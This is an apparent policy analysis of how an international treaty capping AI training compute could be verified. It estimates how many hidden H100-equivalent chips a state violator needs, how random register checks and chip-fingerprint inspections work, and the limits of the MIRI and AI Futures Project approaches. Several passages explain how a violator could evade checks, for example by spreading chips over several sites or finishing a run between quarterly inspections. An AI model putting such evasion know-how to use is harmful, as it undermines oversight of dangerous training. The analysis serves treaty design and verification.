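In the low-need case, a skilled violator follows a known recipe at a single site and trains for two years. In the high-need case, a struggling violator wastes most of its computing on experiments and failed runs, spreads its chips over a hundred small sites and has to finish in six months. In the middle case, a competent team works at one site for a year.

| | Low need | Middle | High need |
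|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (U) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Trial-run factor (k) | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |
| Dispersal efficiency (E) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Concealment period (T) | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| H100e for 10^24 FLOP | 38 | 180 | 5,300 |
| H100e for 10^25 FLOP | 380 | 1,800 | 53,000 |
| H100e for 10^26 FLOP | 3,800 | 18,000 | 530,000 |
| H100e for 10^27 FLOP | 38,000 | 180,000 | 5.3 million |

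For example, the middle figure for 10^24 FLOP is 10^24 × 2 / (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 1 × 3.16 × 10^7), or about 180 chips.

If the state only wants to exceed the cap, E is about 0.95 instead of 0.4, and the high-need figure for 10^24 falls from 5,300 to 2,200.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of H100s needed in the low-need case. 19 H100s or three Rubins would then be enough to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With each chip rated in its fastest usable format, the low-need case requires 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s at that cap, and this amount rises in proportion to the cap.

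### Where the spread comes from

The high-need figures are 139 times the low-need ones.

| Input | Low need | High need | Effect on the number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-run factor | 1.2 | 5 | 4.2 times |
| Concealment period | 2 years | 6 months | 4 times |
| Utilization | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 times |
| Dispersal efficiency | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| All four | | | 139 times |

No single input dominates, and the remaining range would still be 33-fold even if inspectors knew k exactly. T is the only input over which they have some influence. If they showed in exercises that they could find any hidden site within six months, the low-need figure for 10^24 would rise from 38 chips to about 150.

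The four inputs are linked, so they are more likely to all be at the same extreme than if they varied independently. Engineers who get high utilization probably also have fewer failed runs, and a state with no competitors can choose to train for two years. The low-need case therefore describes a realistic opponent. The usual way to combine ranges, which is to take the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms, gives a spread of only 12-fold because it assumes the inputs are independent.

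### What 10,000 hidden H100e could do

The next table shows how long a single site at the limit of satellite detection, about 10,000 H100e, would take to reach each cap.

| Cap | Skilled violator (U 0.50, k 1.2) | Middle case (U 0.35, k 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 1 week |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 months | 22 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 18 years |

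One site too small for satellites to find could therefore break a cap of 10^26 within the two years that inspectors have to plan for, but not a cap of 10^27. A state with more chips could reach 10^27 in two years by using five sites with about 8,000 H100e each, even after losing 5% of their time to exchanging data.

The only obstacle is then how many chips the state can get. For a treaty that began at the end of 2026, even the low end of the *Plan A* estimate, 50,000 H100e, exceeds the 38,000 that a skilled violator needs for 10^27. A prepared state could plausibly break any of the proposed caps, although a higher cap still forces it to hide more chips from more people.

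### Shares of the world's chips

The world will have about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. The middle case for a cap of 10^27 is 0.37% of that stock, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the world's AI computing to rule out a run that breaks the cap. Under a cap of 10^24, the middle case is less than four parts per million. These shares would be half as large for a violator training in 8-bit, because Epoch AI measures the world's stock by 8-bit speed.

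Public records are improving quickly but still fall far short of this standard. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its catalog of sites covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cited. Treaty inspectors would have better access, but MIRI still expects them to miss some chips. One member of its staff says nobody knows how many, but guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100e.

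The share of the world's chips needed to break the cap also shrinks as the world builds more of them. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2027, the middle-case share for 10^27 will fall from 0.37% to 0.14%. If inspectors kept missing the same percentage of chips each year, the number they missed would keep growing.

### Random checks of registered chips

Once chips are in a register, inspectors can detect that some are missing without checking every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips at short notice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA plans its checks in a similar way. The IAEA's detection probability is the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a significant quantity.

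Suppose that D chips are missing from a register of S. A random check fails to find a missing chip with probability 1 − D/S, and n checks all fail with probability (1 − D/S)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05. When D/S is small, the answer is close to

n = 3 × S / D,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this rule to a register of 50 million identical H100s.

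| Cap | Missing share, middle case | Checks, middle case | Checks, low need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 per million | 820,000 | 3.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 37 per million | 82,000 | 390,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.037% | 8,200 | 39,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.37% | 820 | 3,900 |

Inspectors could easily do the 820 checks needed at the highest cap, but the lowest cap needs 820,000, and errors in the records add to the difference in workload. Suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong for an innocent reason, such as someone throwing away a broken chip without reporting it. Inspectors would find about one such error in 820 checks. In 820,000 checks, they would find about 820, along with roughly three chips that a violator had taken, and they would have to investigate every case to tell them apart.

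Real chips differ in speed, and a violator would take the fastest ones. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies the same problem with nuclear material, assuming that a state empties as few containers as possible. Under a cap of 10^24, the middle case is 180 missing H100s but only 46 missing Rubins, which are four times as hard to find by random checks. Inspectors can correct for this by checking each chip with a probability proportional to its speed. A Rubin is then four times as likely to be checked as an H100, and the expected number of finds depends only on how much computing power is missing.

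Checking whole racks saves time but helps little at low caps. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, even one missing rack of Rubins is too many, and inspectors would have to visit 95% of the world's racks to have a 95% chance of discovering that it was missing.

Random checks also miss chips that never entered the register, which would be most of the hidden chips in the supply estimates. The tolerance has to cover both these chips and registered chips that go missing. Under a cap of 10^27, for example, it might be 38,000 H100e in total. If analysts believed that 30,000 H100e had escaped the first inventory, only 8,000 H100e of registered chips could safely go missing, and the number of checks needed would rise from 3,900 to almost 19,000.

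### Checking what registered chips have done

A chip can be where the register lists it and still be training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips should save a fingerprint of the model in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the owner's training records. A single chip with an unexplained fingerprint would expose the whole run.

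The number of chips to inspect in each round is

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × M/T.

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that took part, f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, M is the number of days between rounds, and T is the length of the run in days. The term 1 − e^(−f × M) is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint since the last round.

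In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a 30-day run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed the run needs about 3,800 chips, so q is 3.8%. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those chips save at least one during the run. Each random inspection then has a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and 63 inspections a month, or about 770 a year, give a 90% chance of exposing it.

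Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can do a thousand a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so 50 million H100e would require about 390 inspectors. Lowering the cap to 10^24 FLOP would raise that to about 3,900.

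The method is guaranteed to work only for runs of at least twice the limit, because fingerprints from the first half of such a run look the same as those from a legal run. It also needs tamper-resistant firmware, which most existing chips lack. Shavit warned that old chips without this firmware limit how small a run inspectors can reliably detect.

### Which case to guard against

The tolerance for missing chips should be based on the case where a violator needs the fewest chips. This creates extra work for inspectors if the violator is less capable than assumed, but it makes them less likely to miss a violation.

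The less demanding assumptions are useful when inspectors find a secret stock and have to decide what it proves. Suppose they find 100 H100e that have been running for a year. A skilled team could have reached 10^24 FLOP with them in nine months, but a struggling team at a single site would have needed almost 11 years. The inspectors therefore can't tell from the count alone whether there was a violation, and would have to examine the chips, the files and the staff.

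The low-need case is easy to use under a cap of 10^27, where it allows 38,000 H100e to be missing. Under a cap of 10^24 it allows only 38, less than one chip in a million, and no plausible inventory will be that accurate. The number of missing chips would always exceed the threshold, so inspectors would learn nothing from finding that it had. Negotiators would then have to choose a higher cap or rely on something other than the chip count.

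### How often to inspect

Suppose inspectors check a share r of all registered chips each year, on random dates. If N chips are missing for T years, inspectors can expect to discover that r × N × T of them are gone. Because N × T is the size of the run in H100-years, a violator that takes half as many chips for twice as long faces the same risk. Shavit found a similar result for fingerprint inspections, where a longer run improves a violator's chance of escape by less than 5%.

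For a 95% chance of finding a missing chip before the run ends, r × N × T has to be about 3. In the middle case for 10^25 FLOP, N × T is 1,800 H100-years, so inspectors would have to check about 0.16% of the register each year, which is the 82,000 chips in the table. To find the run by its halfway point, they would have to check twice as many.

Spreading the checks over random dates is safer than making one large visit every few months. A skilled violator with 3,800 missing H100e could pass 10^25 FLOP in less than 11 weeks and return the chips before the next quarterly inspection.

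Chips outside the register face no checks at all, so inspectors should keep the two-year assumption for them however often they check the rest.

### One tolerance for each state or one for all

If every state had its own tolerance of 38,000 H100e under a cap of 10^27, ten allied states could each hide 3,800 and jointly train a forbidden model. Splitting the run across borders would reduce its efficiency only slightly. A tolerance for each company would be weaker still because, as Shavit points out, a government could force several firms to contribute chips.

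Shavit's solution is to treat all owners as one and sample the world's whole stock. This works well for random checks. In the ten-state example, checks designed to find 38,000 missing chips worldwide would have only a 26% chance of finding a missing chip in any given state, but a 95% chance of finding one somewhere. Inspectors would therefore need a central office to collect all the results.

A single world total is harder to apply to chips that never entered the register, since nobody can say which state has them. It would also add together the unaccounted-for chips of states that would never share a secret model, such as the United States and China. A reasonable compromise is to set one tolerance for each group of states that might cooperate. Inspectors could divide it among the members in proportion to their registered computing power, so a state with a tenth of its group's total would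 get a tenth of the tolerance.

### Common errors

Any estimate of this kind can be checked quickly against a training run whose chip count is known. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 89 days at a utilization of about 0.37. The formula gives 13,500 H100s, about 18% fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used. An error of half or more would suggest one of the mistakes below.

| Mistake | Effect | How it shows |
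|---|---|---|
| Using the H100's 8-bit speed for 16-bit training | Half as many chips as the run needs | An H100-year at 40% comes to 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.25 × 10^22 |
| Reading H100e as a number of chips | Too many chips, by 2.5 times for recent Google ones | The total exceeds the number of serial numbers |
| Leaving out experiments and failed runs | Too few chips, by up to 10 times for a large company | Known developers seem to have far more chips than they need |
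| Counting breakdowns in U and again as a separate loss | Too many chips | The efficiency of a well-run site falls below that of any known run |
| Dividing by an old world total | Too large a share | The share differs between sources that agree on the number of chips |
| Treating every chip sold as installed | Millions of chips seem to be hidden | The gap is about the size of one quarter's sales |
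| Comparing a total stock with the detection limit for one site | A scattered stock seems easy to find | The result is the same for one site as for twenty |

The first mistake is easy to make because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100e by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The second mistake can be large for new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e.

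Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were operating. The other 4 million are more than 20 times the middle case for a cap of 10^27, so a treaty would have to register chips starting at the factory.

### Setting the cap where hidden sites can be found

Negotiators could set the cap higher than any undetectable site could reach. Koopmanschap and Barten don't recommend a particular cap, but their analysis leads in this direction. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. For each task they look for a breaking point, the facility size below which a method stops working.

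As the cap is lowered, finding hidden chips becomes unreliable first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Controlling new chips depends much less on the cap. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually under any cap and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole facility.

A cap above this breaking point would be credible because law-abiding states could be fairly confident that nobody was cheating, and inspectors would have a manageable number of buildings to check. In the low-need case, a site of 10,000 H100e could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, so an enforceable cap would have to be at least that high.

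A cap high enough to enforce may be too high to prevent the training runs the treaty is meant to stop. If inspectors also had to allow for a deliberately concealed site of 100,000 H100e, the upper end of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible, the enforceable cap would rise to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above every proposed cap and about the size of the largest runs of 2026. Better training methods would also make a training run at the cap more dangerous every year.

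### Keeping a low cap and gathering nearly every chip

MIRI would keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP and try to bring almost all chips into monitored buildings. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance, since neither would trust the other's reports.

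The low cap leaves a margin for error, so a covert run that barely exceeds 10^24 would probably do little harm. If the real danger began at 10^27, a skilled violator would need 38,000 H100e instead of 38, and inspectors could tolerate a larger hidden stock. That stock would also shrink as chips wore out, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 10,000 hidden H100e would take about 25 years to fall below 38.

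But MIRI's own guess about missing chips implies that a determined state could use up the whole margin. In two years, a skilled violator could do 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP with 10,000 H100e, or 260 times the cap, and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP with 500,000 H100e, or 13,000 times the cap. Counting chips would not be enough to enforce such a treaty.

MIRI therefore also relies on other safeguards, including its proposed ban on research into better training methods. Inspectors would check the code of every declared run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved methods, so a covert team couldn't test new ideas at scale on declared chips. Violators would face penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of their data centers. MIRI assumes that governments would accept intrusive inspections and impose these penalties if they believed superintelligence would kill everyone.

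The research ban may be the weakest of these safeguards. MIRI cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent advances in training methods took less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, so limits on chips would not have stopped them, and inspectors would have to watch people instead. MIRI guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. It acknowledges that verification would be much harder if AI systems did the research, and AI systems seem to be getting closer to doing so. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents, valued at market prices, about every month.

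A low cap also means more groups could afford to break it, since 38 H100s cost only about $1.2 million. One reader asked MIRI how the treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel. A MIRI staff member called this a non-trivial problem and compared it to keeping other weapons of mass destruction from such groups. Governments would go after chip smugglers, and few researchers would have both the skills and the willingness to work for a cartel.

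Under the treaty, governments would also have to guess what a hidden project had achieved. Some people have suggested that the inspectorate run a supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a violator might have. MIRI is undecided, because this might be a sensible security test or might create the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Staying ahead of a small covert project

The AI Futures Project assumes that inspectors will miss some chips and tries to make those chips matter less. In *Plan A*, declared computing keeps growing, and by 2029 the world has 400 times as much computing as the covert project. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology for monitoring the declared data centers could be ready in one to two years.

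Under this approach, the tolerance is a share of the world's computing instead of a fixed number of chips, so the number of chips it covers grows with the world's stock. A share also suits what inspectors can realistically achieve. In a discussion published with *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project explains that new training methods spread to covert teams but chips don't. The plan therefore restricts progress in methods and lets AI improve mainly through more computing, which a hidden project can't match.

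A large lead over a hidden project doesn't make that project harmless. In the middle case, the 1.5 million H100e in the AI Futures Project's median estimate could do 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, eight times the highest proposed cap. Taking this approach effectively means accepting that someone could secretly exceed the cap.

The lead over any single developer would also be much smaller than 400-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among the leading AI developers, had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. A covert project with 1% of the world's stock at that time would have had 200,000 H100e, about an eighth as many. OpenAI also used about half of its computing to serve customers, which a covert project wouldn't have to do.

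*Additional research for Plan A* reports another objection, from the researcher Tom Davidson, that all the extra declared computing would be "dry tinder". If the treaty collapsed, the owners of that computing could quickly use it for the research the treaty had held back, and AI might then advance faster than if there had never been a treaty.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a version of the plan could avoid this by restricting computing more than methods, and thinks this would be easier to enforce. But a smaller declared stock would reduce the lead over a covert project. If the world had 20 million H100e instead of 200 million, 500,000 hidden ones would be 2.5% of the total, and the lead would fall from 400-fold to 40-fold.
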